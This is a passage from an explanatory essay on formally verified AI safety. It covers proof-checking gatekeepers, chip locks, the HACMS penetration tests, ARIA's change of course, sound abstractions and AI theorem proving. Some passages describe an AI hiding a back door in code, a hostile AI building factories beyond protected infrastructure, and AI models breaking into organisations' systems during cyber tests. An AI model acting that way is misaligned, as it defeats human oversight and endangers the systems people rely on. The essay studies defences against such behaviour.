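Self-modification doesn't necessarily invalidate a proof either. Suppose the hospitals' purchasing agent can rewrite itself in any way, but a separate, fixed program blocks every order for a product that isn't on an approved list. A proof that the program blocks all such orders concerns only the program, so it remains valid however the agent changes, provided the agent cannot alter or bypass the program. The proof covers much less than the hospitals' full specification, since a ward can still misuse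 an approved product.

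## The case for proving narrower claims

The program that blocks unapproved orders is a small example of what supporters of a third view want. They would leave most of the open world out of the model and prove claims about the systems an AI would have to go through to do harm, such as chips, networks and machines that take commands. Because people design these systems, they can also redesign them to make the proofs manageable. In the hospital network, an engineer could prove that an infusion pump accepts a new dose only from an authorised account, without knowing anything about the patients.

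### Designing systems for proof

Omohundro defends this view in his replies to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, where he says critics have the argument backwards. He claims that a complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe and that powerful AI systems will find its flaws. He doesn't claim that formal methods can guarantee any safety property someone might want. Proofs might someday help decide which DNA sequences are harmful or how a car should cross a city, but he mainly wants them for "much more mundane things", such as showing that a computer ran a program correctly or that a component is genuine.

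Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem. Omohundro answers that engineers can choose designs that the model describes well. Chip designers, for example, follow layout rules that keep the electrical behaviour within limits where the simple model of ones and zeros holds.

Omohundro's design relies on a gatekeeper that checks each result, while the gatekeeper in Dalrymple's first ARIA thesis decides whether an AI system may run at all. In Omohundro's design, the AI system can use any method and run on an untrusted computer, as long as it returns both an answer and a proof that the answer meets a precise specification. Checking the proof is quick even if finding it took months. Suppose a hospital asks an AI for a program that passes messages to its pumps, and the specification says the program must never forward a message without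 a valid digital signature. If the AI hides a back door that lets unsigned messages through, no valid proof exists, so the gatekeeper rejects the program without anyone having to work out what the AI was trying to do.

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper extends the idea to hardware. Data-centre chips would not run an AI program without a certificate of safety, and factories would not sell chips that lacked this check. Drones and DNA synthesisers would have similar locks. To stop an owner from removing the lock, Omohundro suggests a secure component like the one Apple builds into its devices, with added sensors that detect tampering and erase the device's secret keys.

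Only part of the proposal avoids the gap in scale. The lock requires proof of only a narrow claim, that the chip runs nothing without a certificate, but the certificate might have to prove a much broader one. The 2023 paper also calls for AI that provably never lies and never invents a bioweapon, and proving that would require a model of much more than a chip.

Omohundro also argues, from Gödel's completeness theorem, that any safety property a system really has must have a formal proof. This overstates the theorem, which covers only statements that hold in every structure satisfying the axioms. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and open every valve in a factory if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program never opens the valves, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no proof from those axioms can show this.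 Omohundro's practical advice is still sound, because engineers can avoid building such programs. For instance, he recommends a time limit and a safe fallback when a search might take unpredictably long.

### The helicopter that attackers could not take over

The best evidence for the narrower approach comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes its work on vehicles including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. Fisher led the programme, so the account isn't independent, but professional penetration testers attacked the vehicles.

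The testers began with six weeks on the original vehicles. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, which came to about 80,000 lines, and proved three things about it:

- The software is memory safe, which rules out a large family of attacks that make a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch.
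- It drops every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- The motor controller eventually acts on every well-formed, authenticated message that reaches the craft.

The testers got another six weeks, with all the source code and design documents, and could not break in.

The next version was harder to protect because it included unverified software. One computer ran both the critical code and an ordinary Linux system with a camera application. seL4, a verified microkernel, separated the two. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what each program can access. The researchers gave the testers full control of the Linux system, and in one test the testers attacked from it while the quadcopter was flying. They destroyed the camera application, but everything the quadcopter needed for flight kept working. They also failed to disrupt the helicopter,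 and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

In the final phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides any command that would take the helicopter outside a set area. Neither malware loaded by a maintenance worker nor a camera with malware already installed could make the helicopter leave that area.

These proofs needed no model of the attackers' plans. A message of 100 bytes can take about 10²⁴¹ forms, and one rule about credentials covers all of them. Because every message is a string of bits, engineers can be sure they have accounted for every possible message, whereas nobody has a complete list of what nurses do with tubing. The guarantee also holds for as long as the software runs.

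But the proofs cover very little of the physical world. The quadrotor proof in the verification competition covers five seconds of motion and doesn't consider hackers. The HACMS proofs do, but they don't show whether a gust of wind could flip the craft. If an authorised operator orders the quadcopter to fly into a crowd, the third proof guarantees that the motors will respond, and the geofence helps only if the crowd is outside the permitted area.

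HACMS also left out attackers with physical access and assumed that the hardware works correctly. Even a remote attacker can break the second assumption. Omohundro mentions Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses certain memory cells so often that nearby cells change their values. A proof that seL4 keeps two programs apart is worth much less if one can alter the other's memory this way. Omohundro wants to formally model the electrical effect too, which is sensible but makes the model larger.

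The rule about credentials also depends on a cryptographic assumption, because it is useful only if attackers can't forge credentials. Omohundro explains that cryptographers usually take it as an axiom, without proof, that some functions are easy to compute and very hard to reverse. If this is false, many security proofs no longer apply.

Experience with CompCert, a verified compiler, suggests that proofs are reliable where their assumptions hold. When the researcher John Regehr tested compilers on randomly generated programs, the bugs he found in CompCert were in a part the proof didn't cover and in the model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, he had found none of the middle-stage errors that he found in every other compiler he tested.

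Such proofs take a lot of work, however. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. Designing and writing it took two person-years, proving it took eleven, and improving the proof tools took another nine. At eleven person-years per 10,000 lines, proving a program of ten million lines would take 11,000 person-years. Kernels are unusually hard to verify, and CompCert took only three person-years in total. Even so, Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever verify all software this thoroughly. They advise engineers to verify the parts that protect the rest, as seL4 protected the flight software.

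### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers, and it has since moved towards this narrower kind of work. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explains why the programme cancelled the second phase of its machine-learning strand. That phase would have funded a team to develop AI systems that could use the programme's modelling and proof tools. For a year, commercial models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon gain many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably not select a team.

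Dalrymple decided to broaden the tools instead, from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and less formal kinds of knowledge. He favoured a formally verified firewall as a demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires, and he expects AI to make skilled attackers more common. HACMS was his precedent, and Fisher was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

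He gives two reasons for this choice. The first is speed. If AI is going to change society sooner than he had thought, the programme must have an effect sooner too, and results come faster in information technology than elsewhere. The second is that he wants tools that let people oversee AI systems as those systems take on longer research tasks.

Ammann, now the programme director, set out the new plan in the thesis of May 2026. The plan moves the £18 million once meant for machine learning, about 30% of the programme's £59 million budget, into tools. She thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. It will start with cybersecurity because the need is urgent and she sees unusual potential for progress there. Richer systems, such as energy networks and medical devices, are to follow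 as the tools mature, although the programme ends in 2027.

On ARIA's own account, this is mostly not a concession that the gap is too large. Faster AI progress is no reason to think world models are harder to build, and the lack of international agreement is a political obstacle. ARIA says its conviction in the original vision is unchanged. Ammann's list of possible applications still includes vaccine supply chains and hospital triage, and she wants a modelling language that can express uncertainty nobody can assign probabilities to. Starting with firewalls is only weak evidence of doubt about the rest, since an optimist about world models might also start there.

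Narrower claims still have a political advantage. A verified firewall protects the power company that installs it even if no other company does, whereas a gatekeeper gives no protection against AI systems whose developers refuse to use one.

Ammann concedes that models of epidemics, ecosystems, economies and other scientific subjects may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency", because their evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain. She doesn't define consistency, but it presumably means that the parts of a model agree with one another and with the stated evidence. If an epidemic model predicted 2,000 hospital admissions and a purchasing model assumed 1,000, a consistency check would catch the mismatch. If both models assumed 1,000 but 2,000 patients arrived, the check would pass and the hospital would run out of drugs.

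That is useful for catching mistakes, but much less than guaranteed-safe AI requires of a world model. The concession covers only some of the planned applications, and Ammann says "may". But an AI system that acts in the open world would affect these kinds of systems, so Ammann is still conceding something about the hardest part of the gap.

### What a secure system can still do to others

A program can be secure against every attack and still damage another system, such as a database server with an unknown flaw. The commenter who gave this example strongly favours code that carries its own proofs, and thinks proving everything a program does is beyond today's practice but within reach of current techniques. Proving that the program harms no other system is a different kind of task, because a specification that forbade it to affect anything would make it useless.

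Omohundro's approach avoids much of this problem by protecting the server, so nobody has to prove that every program is harmless to it. With 1,000 programs and 1,000 servers, there are a million pairs in which a program might damage a server, but 1,000 proofs would be enough if each showed that a different server withstands any input. For example, AI models broke into three organisations' systems during cyber tests. A proof about those organisations' own defences would not have depended on whether someone else's test environment was isolated.

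This works only for verified servers. Omohundro expects engineers to spend some time combining proven components in unproven ways, and he warns that every unproven part is a potential vulnerability.

A verified server will also carry out a harmful request if the request is valid. In the drug shortage caused by a rumour, for example, every order is genuine and every computer could be working exactly as proved. Omohundro also wants social mechanisms that resist manipulation, but no engineer can prove what an employee will do after reading a message, even though the message itself is just another string of bits.

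Proofs about physical infrastructure have similar limits. In 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and Omohundro cited this as a case for better safety engineering. Another commenter replied that a safe voyage requires much more than a safe design: managers must keep essential safety features, shipbuilders must follow the plans, operators must maintain the ship, and nothing unforeseen can go wrong. A proof helps mainly with the design, which the commenter thought was seldom the source of failure.

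Omohundro agrees that this describes today's world. But he expects robots to take over much of the physical work and every physical system to have a "digital twin", a detailed computer model of it. Formal rules could then govern everything from raw materials to maintenance. He accepts that nobody can prevent all physical failures, and aims to bound their probability and limit the damage. This might work, but it would require modeling much of the world that the narrower approach was supposed to leave out.

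An AI might also avoid the protected infrastructure. One commenter suggests that a hostile AI could set up self-replicating factories underground or in space and build whatever it needed there. Omohundro calls this problem "potentially huge". His long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the period before that exists will be the most dangerous. For that period, he suggests networks of sensors that provably report nothing unless they detect a specified situation. Rival countries might accept such sensors in a treaty because they would not reveal other secrets. He admits he doesn't yet understand the dynamics very well.

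Hardware that people already own is a more immediate problem, because a lock on new chips doesn't restrict old ones. Omohundro noted in 2024 that one open AI model could run on a $90 computer. He expects society to rebuild its infrastructure on a large scale only after AI-powered attacks cause serious destruction, so he wants detailed plans ready before then.

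## Whether abstraction can shrink the world and stay sound

Proofs about chips, kernels and networks leave most of the world out of the model. A guarantee about patients or markets needs a model that includes much more of it, but no model can have a variable for every nurse and every box of gloves. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI therefore rely heavily on sound abstractions, which are smaller models that include every behavior of the larger model. Some systems with millions of variables have very good abstractions, but others have no useful ones.

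### What the definition requires

Dalrymple and colleagues give the formal definition in a footnote. The detailed system has a set of states X and a rule f, which takes each state to a probability distribution over next states. The abstraction has its own set of states A, normally much smaller, and its own rule g. A relation a connects the two by giving each detailed state its possible descriptions in A. The abstraction is sound if

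f ; a ⪯ a ; g.

The semicolon means "and then", and ⪯ can be read as "is allowed by". On the left, the detailed system takes a step and someone describes the result. On the right, someone describes the present state and the small model takes a step from that description. The small model has to allow whatever the detailed system does.

Suppose two hospital wards hold 60 and 40 boxes of gloves, each uses at most 10 boxes a day, and no deliveries arrive. The small model tracks only the total, which starts at 100 and can fall by 0 to 20 a day. If the wards use 7 and 3 boxes, they have 53 and 37 left. That total of 90 is within the small model's range of 80 to 100 for the first day. The same check works for any starting stocks and any permitted use, and repeating it covers any number of days.

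This abstraction is sound, but it can't show that both wards will have gloves tomorrow. A total of 90 could mean 90 boxes in one ward and none in the other. For a proof to carry over to the real wards, a description must count as unsafe if it fits even one unsafe state, and every possible total fits at least one such state.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since every system has a sound abstraction with a single state that allows anything to happen next.

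The relation a also has to describe every detailed state. Suppose the modellers forget that a nurse might tape the wrong tubing to a pump, and the relation gives that situation no description. In a version of the definition without probabilities, the left side is then empty for that step, so the condition holds whatever the small model allows, and the proof doesn't cover the taped tubing.

### A building with any number of rooms

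A building whose rooms exchange heat shows how well abstraction can work. A full model needs a temperature for every room. It also needs a number for every pair of neighbouring rooms, to say how easily heat passes between them, and that number changes whenever someone opens a door. The temperature of room i follows

dTᵢ/dt = hᵢ − λ(Tᵢ − T_out) + Σⱼ kᵢⱼ(Tⱼ − Tᵢ).

The three terms are the warming from the room's own heater, the loss to the outside air and the exchange with other rooms.

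Now keep only m, the temperature of whichever room is hottest at the moment. No other room is warmer, so the exchange term can't heat the hottest room, and leaving it out can only overstate how fast m rises. If no heater warms a room faster than h, then

dm/dt ≤ h − λ(m − T_out).

If h is 2 °C per hour, λ is 0.1 per hour and the outside temperature is 10 °C, a room at 30 °C loses 0.1 × 20 = 2 °C per hour, the most any heater can supply. So if every room starts below 30 °C, none will ever pass it. The inequality also gives tighter limits for shorter times. If the hottest room starts at 20 °C, for instance, no room can be above 26.3 °C after ten hours.

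The result is the same for ten rooms or ten million. It holds whatever people do with the internal doors, because the argument requires only that the exchange numbers are never negative. So a proof can leave some human behaviour unconstrained, but not all of it. An occupant who brings in a second heater might double h, which would raise the limit to 50 °C. A machine that pumped heat from a cool room into a hot one would invalidate the argument.

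The small model also loses precision. If only one of two rooms is heated and heat passes between them at a rate of 0.5 per hour, the heated room levels off at about 20.9 °C, but the small model still gives only an upper bound of 30 °C. If the safety limit were 25 °C, the verifier would raise a false alarm.

Whether the loss matters depends on the question. The heated block in the verification competition has no heater, so no point in it can get hotter than the hottest starting temperature, 1.1. This takes one line to prove, for any number of mesh points. But the benchmark concerns the temperature at the centre of the block, which peaks at 0.01161, so this limit is about 95 times too high.

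### One reader in a million

Suppose an AI system writes a guide to servicing gas boilers, and a million people read it. The guide is accurate, but someone will be hurt if even one reader leaves a certain valve open. A model that records whether each reader left the valve open has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with about 301,000 digits. If it doesn't matter which reader makes the mistake, the model can just count the open valves, which takes only 1,000,001 states.

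That is an enormous reduction, and it is sound, but the model also needs a rule for how the count may change. Nothing known about readers in general excludes any value, so the rule has to allow everything from zero to a million, while the specification requires zero. The resulting bound is vacuous, because the verifier can report only that someone may get hurt, whether the guide is careful or reckless.

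Adding an average doesn't fix the model. If a survey found that 99.99% of a million readers close the valve, give or take 0.01 percentage points, the number of valves left open could be anywhere from 0 to 200. Probabilities might distinguish the careful guide from the reckless one, but only if we could justify the figures.

Harm in the boiler example depends on one case among many, just as the highest temperature in the building depends on a single room. But a physical law limits the temperature in every room, so the proof doesn't have to identify the hottest one. The boiler example differs because no known law similarly limits what a reader might do with a valve.

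Systems where abstraction has worked in this field usually have some regularity that remains when details are removed. In the chemical reaction from the competition, it is conservation, since the three concentrations always add up to the same total. The proof about cruise control for any number of cars relies largely on symmetry, because one argument covers every neighbouring pair. The building depends on monotonicity, which means that raising one quantity can move another in only one direction. A warmer neighbour never makes a room cooler, so checking the most extreme case covers all the milder ones.

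Social systems can have such regularities too. In the drug shortage caused by a rumour, nine buyers inflated their orders, and the factory divided 1,000 boxes among all ten buyers in proportion to their orders. The tenth buyer's share always falls when another order rises, so the worst case is that the other nine all order as much as they can. If the factory accepts no order above 120 boxes, a tenth buyer who orders 100 is sure of about 85. This holds whatever rumours the others believe, so the proof doesn't need to model their psychology. Without the cap, the tenth buyer's share can shrink towards zero as the other orders grow.

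Sensitivity to small details makes sound abstraction harder. If a small difference doubles every day, it is about a thousand times larger after ten days. To stay sound, an abstraction that rounds the starting state must widen its range of outcomes at the same rate, until the range covers nearly everything.

Some researchers would accept a small, measured error in place of strict soundness. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that, as it acts, an agent should refine a predictive model and build a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can analyse. The agent could then detect and correct departures from its specification while it runs. As evidence that this is feasible, the paper cites recent work on learning world models with a measurable abstraction error, and on using learned local models to improve an agent's behaviour with a safety guarantee.

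This could suit a robot that repeatedly meets the same kinds of situation. For the boiler guide, it matters a great deal how the error is measured. An average error of one in ten thousand over a million recorded steps could mean that the abstraction was completely wrong at a hundred of them, and those might be the hundred open valves. A limit on the error in every possible state would solve the problem, but we have no such limit for human readers.

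### People as a set of possible actions

If the world model leaves human behaviour nondeterministic, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose, the verifier has to cover every combination of what different people might do. Ten people with five possible behaviours each produce almost ten million combinations, although a regularity such as monotonicity can make it unnecessary to check each one.

The larger difficulty is choosing a set of behaviours wide enough to cover what people do but narrow enough to permit useful actions.

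Some of the most developed attempts to strike this balance concern road traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin by conceding that absolute safety is impossible. A car with others on all sides can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. Their rules, known as responsibility-sensitive safety, ask instead that a self-driving car never cause an accident. When it follows another car in the same lane, it must keep a distance of at least

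vρ + Aρ²/2 + (v + Aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. The car behind needs a time ρ to respond, during which it might accelerate at up to A, and then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest the car in front might brake. The first three terms are the same as the threshold for the braking car that had to stop at a line. The last term gives credit for the distance the car in front must still travel before it can stop.

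If both cars drive at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, and A, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. A driver following two seconds behind at that speed keeps about the same gap.

The formula uses only the front car's speed and a limit on its braking, not whether its driver is tired, distracted or furious. The required distance depends heavily on the braking limit. Assuming that the front car can't brake harder than 4 metres per second squared reduces the distance to about 15 metres. Allowing for a front car that stops dead against a fallen tree raises it to about 65 metres. In busy traffic, a car keeping a 65-metre gap would have to drop back repeatedly as other drivers moved into it.

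*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a verifier that handles whole city scenes while the car is driving. An ordinary planner, which does not need to be trusted, proposes a path. The verifier computes all the places that other road users could reach while obeying the traffic rules. It then looks for a fallback path that branches off the proposed one, avoids all those places and ends in a safe state, such as standing still. If it finds one, the car follows the proposed path. Otherwise, the car follows the fallback from the previous round, which the verifier has already approved.

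In tests of this method on critical situations recorded in real city traffic, the car executed only safe paths, even when its planner ignored other road users entirely. This is an impressive result for a nondeterministic model of people, which doesn't need to predict what a particular driver will do.

The guarantee is that the car causes no accident as long as everyone else obeys the rules. The set of behaviors it covers does not include running a red light. The verifier could stop assuming that a driver will obey a rule once the driver has visibly broken it, but by then the car might have no safe path left.

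Widening the set to include every physically possible movement creates the opposite problem, because it can rule out every path. For example, a robot may have to pass a pedestrian in a corridor four metres wide. A pedestrian who can walk at 1.5 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere across the corridor within 2.7 seconds. If passing takes longer than that, no path avoids every place the pedestrian might be, and a verifier that requires such a path will keep the robot where it is.

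*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) shows that a planner can freeze in a dense crowd because it judges every way forward unsafe, even though people walk through the same crowd without much trouble. Trautman and Krause studied planners that used probabilistic predictions rather than strict sets. They found that better predictions of each person would not prevent freezing, because people get through crowds by making room for one another, and a model that predicts each person separately leaves this out. They therefore built a model that predicts the robot and the pedestrians together. On recordings of people entering and leaving a building, it did about as well as the pedestrians themselves, or better.

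This solution gets the robot moving by relying on what people usually do, but a pedestrian looking at a phone may not make room. A verifier could assume cooperation in its model, but the proof would then cover only pedestrians who cooperate.

The hospitals' purchasing agent faces the same choice with fewer advantages. Brakes have physical limits and a car can usually stop safely, but the agent has to keep ordering for a year. The law also helps less. A model that includes only honest suppliers and nurses who follow procedure leaves out the forged safety certificate and the tubing taped to an old pump. The verifier could then prove that the agent causes no harm as long as everybody else behaves properly. That proof might help to settle who is to blame, but it wouldn't protect a patient from the wrong dose. If the modellers include the taping, the verifier will reject any order for tubing that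 could be taped to an old pump.

Assuming a limit on how many things go wrong at once can give a more useful answer. Suppose five suppliers make a drug, each able to cover 40% of what the hospitals need, and the model assumes that no more than two fail at once. Any three can cover 120%, so the hospitals won't run out. The proof holds whichever two fail, and for whatever reason. But someone has to justify the limit of two, which would be wrong if three of the suppliers depended on the same factory.

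### Whether physics can supply the models

Proving that an abstraction is sound requires either a more detailed model to compare it with or a law that every detailed model would obey. Nobody has such a model of a hospital. The most ambitious option Dalrymple and colleagues suggest is to start from the laws of physics and build upwards in modules, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. The specification would also require the system to stay within the conditions where physicists know their theories are accurate.

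The replies to Dickson's essay contain a long argument about whether this could work. Dickson had written that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like complete sets of symbolic rules. Omohundro answered that physics has one for everyday purposes. He cited a paper in which the physicist Sean Carroll argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity account for everything in ordinary experience. The claim covers energies up to about 10¹¹ electron volts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than ten. Omohundro added that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in physics and experiment, and that some researchers are already translating their field's models into a form that proof-checking software can read.

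A commenter who doubted Carroll's claim also raised an objection about the levels above fundamental physics. He argued that engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and have no good general method for deriving any of them from lower levels. They mostly rely on measurements at the level they care about, and the resulting models often have smaller errors than models built from first principles. They also build things stronger than necessary to dampen effects they can't model. His example was water, which freezes under pressure into unusual forms such as ice VII. He said that someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen an experiment with ice would have no idea that this happens.

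Another commenter, who had worked in molecular dynamics, thought this underrated physics, because at each step from quantum field theory to chemistry to fluids, physicists know what they are leaving out and why they can safely ignore it. For example, they leave out the gravity between water molecules when calculating a freezing point because they can work out that it is far too weak to matter. The commenter mainly argued that an impossibly powerful computer could calculate the freezing point of water from the Standard Model alone. Real computers are nowhere near this. By the commenter's quick estimate, the most exact methods can handle about two nucleons (protons and neutrons), and a single oxygen nucleus has sixteen.

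The sceptic and the molecular dynamics commenter probably agreed about formal verification itself. The sceptic expected it to fail because it would need observations at several levels, and the commenter said the same, insisting only on the narrower point about physics. Another participant noted that Carroll claims only that physicists understand one level of reality under limited conditions, which leaves much that still has to be approximated.

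Good physics can still fall short of a sound abstraction. For decades, the main practical method for calculating a semiconductor's band gap, roughly the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, gave values that were too small. The molecular dynamics commenter cited this as evidence of honesty, since the researchers clearly hadn't adjusted their results to match experiments. But past underestimates don't prove that the method will underestimate the gap of the next material, so a verifier can't soundly use the calculated value as a lower limit on the true one.

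Omohundro accepts that some of the steps lack a general proof. For instance, to derive heat from the motion of particles, physicists assume molecular chaos, which is roughly that molecules about to collide have unrelated velocities. Omohundro would add such assumptions as axioms. He recognises that an AI with extremely fine control over matter might be able to violate them, but thinks this unlikely.

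The proof for the heated building uses the fact that heat flows from warmer rooms to cooler ones, which physicists explain using the same kind of assumption. So even this very successful abstraction has not, strictly, been proven from fundamental physics. A huge amount of observation supports it, though, and no sensible engineer would reject it for lacking that proof. It would be a level 3 model on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, like the braking car's, which is plenty for a building.

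Another commenter objected that even perfect laws don't make complex systems predictable. Three bodies moving under gravity are hard to predict far ahead, and a neural network the size of a brain has many more parts. Omohundro replied that simulation is only one way to prove things. A weight on a spring conserves energy, so an engineer can calculate bounds on its motion for all time without simulating it. If a one-kilogram weight on a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre starts at rest 10 centimetres from its resting point, it will never go further out than that or move faster than one metre per second. The commenter thought it very unlikely that minds built from neural networks have such neat simplifications. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, and said he would rather constrain them and prove that they stay within the constraints.

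A model's level of abstraction can also determine what can be proved. In a discussion of the ship that lost power and hit the bridge in Baltimore, one commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the power would stay on. The proof is hopeless from basic physics but trivial from a circuit diagram, because the power sources in circuit diagrams never fail. The diagram is small and convenient, but it cannot represent a ship with a dead generator, just as the hospital model could not represent the nurse with the tape. The commenter saw no obviously correct level in between, and thought the most anyone could prove was safety against a written list of threats.

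The argument about physics makes little practical difference to the parts of a world model that describe people. Nobody in the discussion suggested deriving a nurse's behaviour from particle physics, so the list of what nurses do would have to come from observation, interviews and accident reports. Like the tests of the car brake, that evidence would mainly cover situations similar to those already on record. A new kind of tubing or a new AI system on the ward could change what the nurses do.

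## Whether AI can build and check the models

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI expect AI systems to do most of the work of building and checking these models. This work involves four different jobs: finding proofs, writing models, writing specifications and testing models against reality. AI is now far better at finding proofs than at the other three.

### Finding proofs

The seL4 microkernel gives a human baseline. Its proof took eleven person-years and has 48 lines for each line of code, which means people verified a little under four lines of code per working day.

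Much of that effort is search, which suits AI unusually well because an AI system can train on the proof checker's results. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write formal proofs through reinforcement learning, according to a November 2025 paper in *Nature*. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a silver medal. A year later, OpenAI claimed that a general language model had solved five problems, a gold-level score, writing its proofs in ordinary prose. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) covers both results. Prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 at under 20%, on slightly stricter criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may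 soon tackle even longer*.

In February 2026 OpenAI tried ten research problems and acknowledged, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. By August it had published solutions to ten problems that had each been open for a decade or more, along with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean users mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", and Quartz (2026) reports that the release contained none. OpenAI puts the computing cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, in a passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

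On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs so far. That percentage matters more for verification than the number of manuscripts, because a proof checker rejects a step with a wrong sign even when the surrounding prose is plausible. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians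 have not confirmed many of the other results, and that the advisory group OpenAI consulted has not endorsed them.

Omohundro wrote in 2024 that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. Judging by this record, the experts seem to have been right, or even a little cautious, though nobody defined that level and OpenAI chose which results to publish.

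Omohundro also predicted that such systems would "open the floodgates" of safety applications. There is less sign of that so far. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) surveys AI-assisted work on software. One system it covers, VeriStruct, verified nearly all the functions in eleven modules for storing data, such as linked lists and hash maps. Another, 3DGen, turned the written standards for 20 network message formats into programs that provably read those messages correctly. But Lahiri says most work in the field still concerns self-contained functions, whereas real software has many parts that run at once and change shared data.

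AI has become very fast at writing unverified code. Ammann cites a test in which an AI system rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that might take a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. At the rate at which seL4 was verified, proving that much code correct would take almost 18 person-years. AI might cut that time enormously, but before anyone can prove a large program correct, someone has to specify in detail what it should do, whereas a mathematical conjecture usually fits in a few lines.

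### Functions that prove stability

The main step in proving something about a physical system is often finding the right function. Suppose a room is x degrees from its target temperature and its heater is y units from its normal output. Every minute, x changes to x/2 + y, and y changes to y/2. To prove that both errors shrink toward zero from any starting point, an engineer can look for a Lyapunov function, which is a function V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and lower after every minute.

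The obvious candidate, x² + y², fails. If the room starts at x = 0 and y = 1, a minute later x is 1 and y is ½, so the sum has risen from 1 to 1.25. But V = x² + 4y² works, because in one minute it falls by

(x/2 − y)² + x²/2 + y².

A sum of squares is never negative, and this one is zero only at the target. Anyone who knows school algebra can check this in a couple of minutes. Finding the 4 is harder, although any number above 16/9 would work here.

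A system with a neural network as its controller may have no simple formula for V, so researchers train a second network, called a neural certificate, to serve as V. Training adjusts this network until its output falls at thousands of sampled states. A verifier then searches for states where the output doesn't fall, and any it finds are added to the training samples. Once the verifier proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid regardless of how the network was trained.

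*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to systems with random disturbances. If V is never negative, starts at 1 or less, falls on average at every step until the system reaches its goal, and is at least 20 in every unsafe state, the chance of entering an unsafe state before reaching the goal is at most 5%, however long that takes. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with £1, can't borrow and plays games that are never better than fair has at most a 5% chance of ever holding £20. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) chains such certificates for longer tasks. The risks build up along the chain, so ten stages with a 1% chance of failure each might fail 10% of the time.

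Ammann writes that checking a neural certificate takes far less computation than finding one. That is clearly true of x² + 4y², but a trained network is harder to check because the verifier has to cover every state, including those between the samples. The verifier can divide the space into cells and use a limit on how fast V can change within each cell, but the number of cells multiplies with every added variable. In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), which applied neural certificates to hardware designs, checking took most of the computing time even though the networks were tiny. The method still scaled better than traditional symbolic techniques.

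The demonstrations on physical systems are small. Žikelić and colleagues used three control tasks. PRoTECT found a certificate covering seven variables for the enzyme model in the verification competition, but that certificate is a polynomial, which is easier to check than a neural network. Larger systems will probably require combining certificates for separate parts, as in the proof about cars following one another.

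A certificate also takes the system's rule of motion as given. The room's rule is two short equations, but someone would first have to write one for the hospital network.

### Writing models

Language models can write a world model as an ordinary program that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. People can read this program, and a verifier can analyse it.

WorldCoder, an early system of this kind, records what happens after each action and has a language model rewrite the program until it reproduces the whole record. It was designed for worlds without chance. *CASSANDRA* (2026) tested it in a simulated environment where the aim is to make a profit, but limited it to variables that didn't depend on chance, so it couldn't model the profit.

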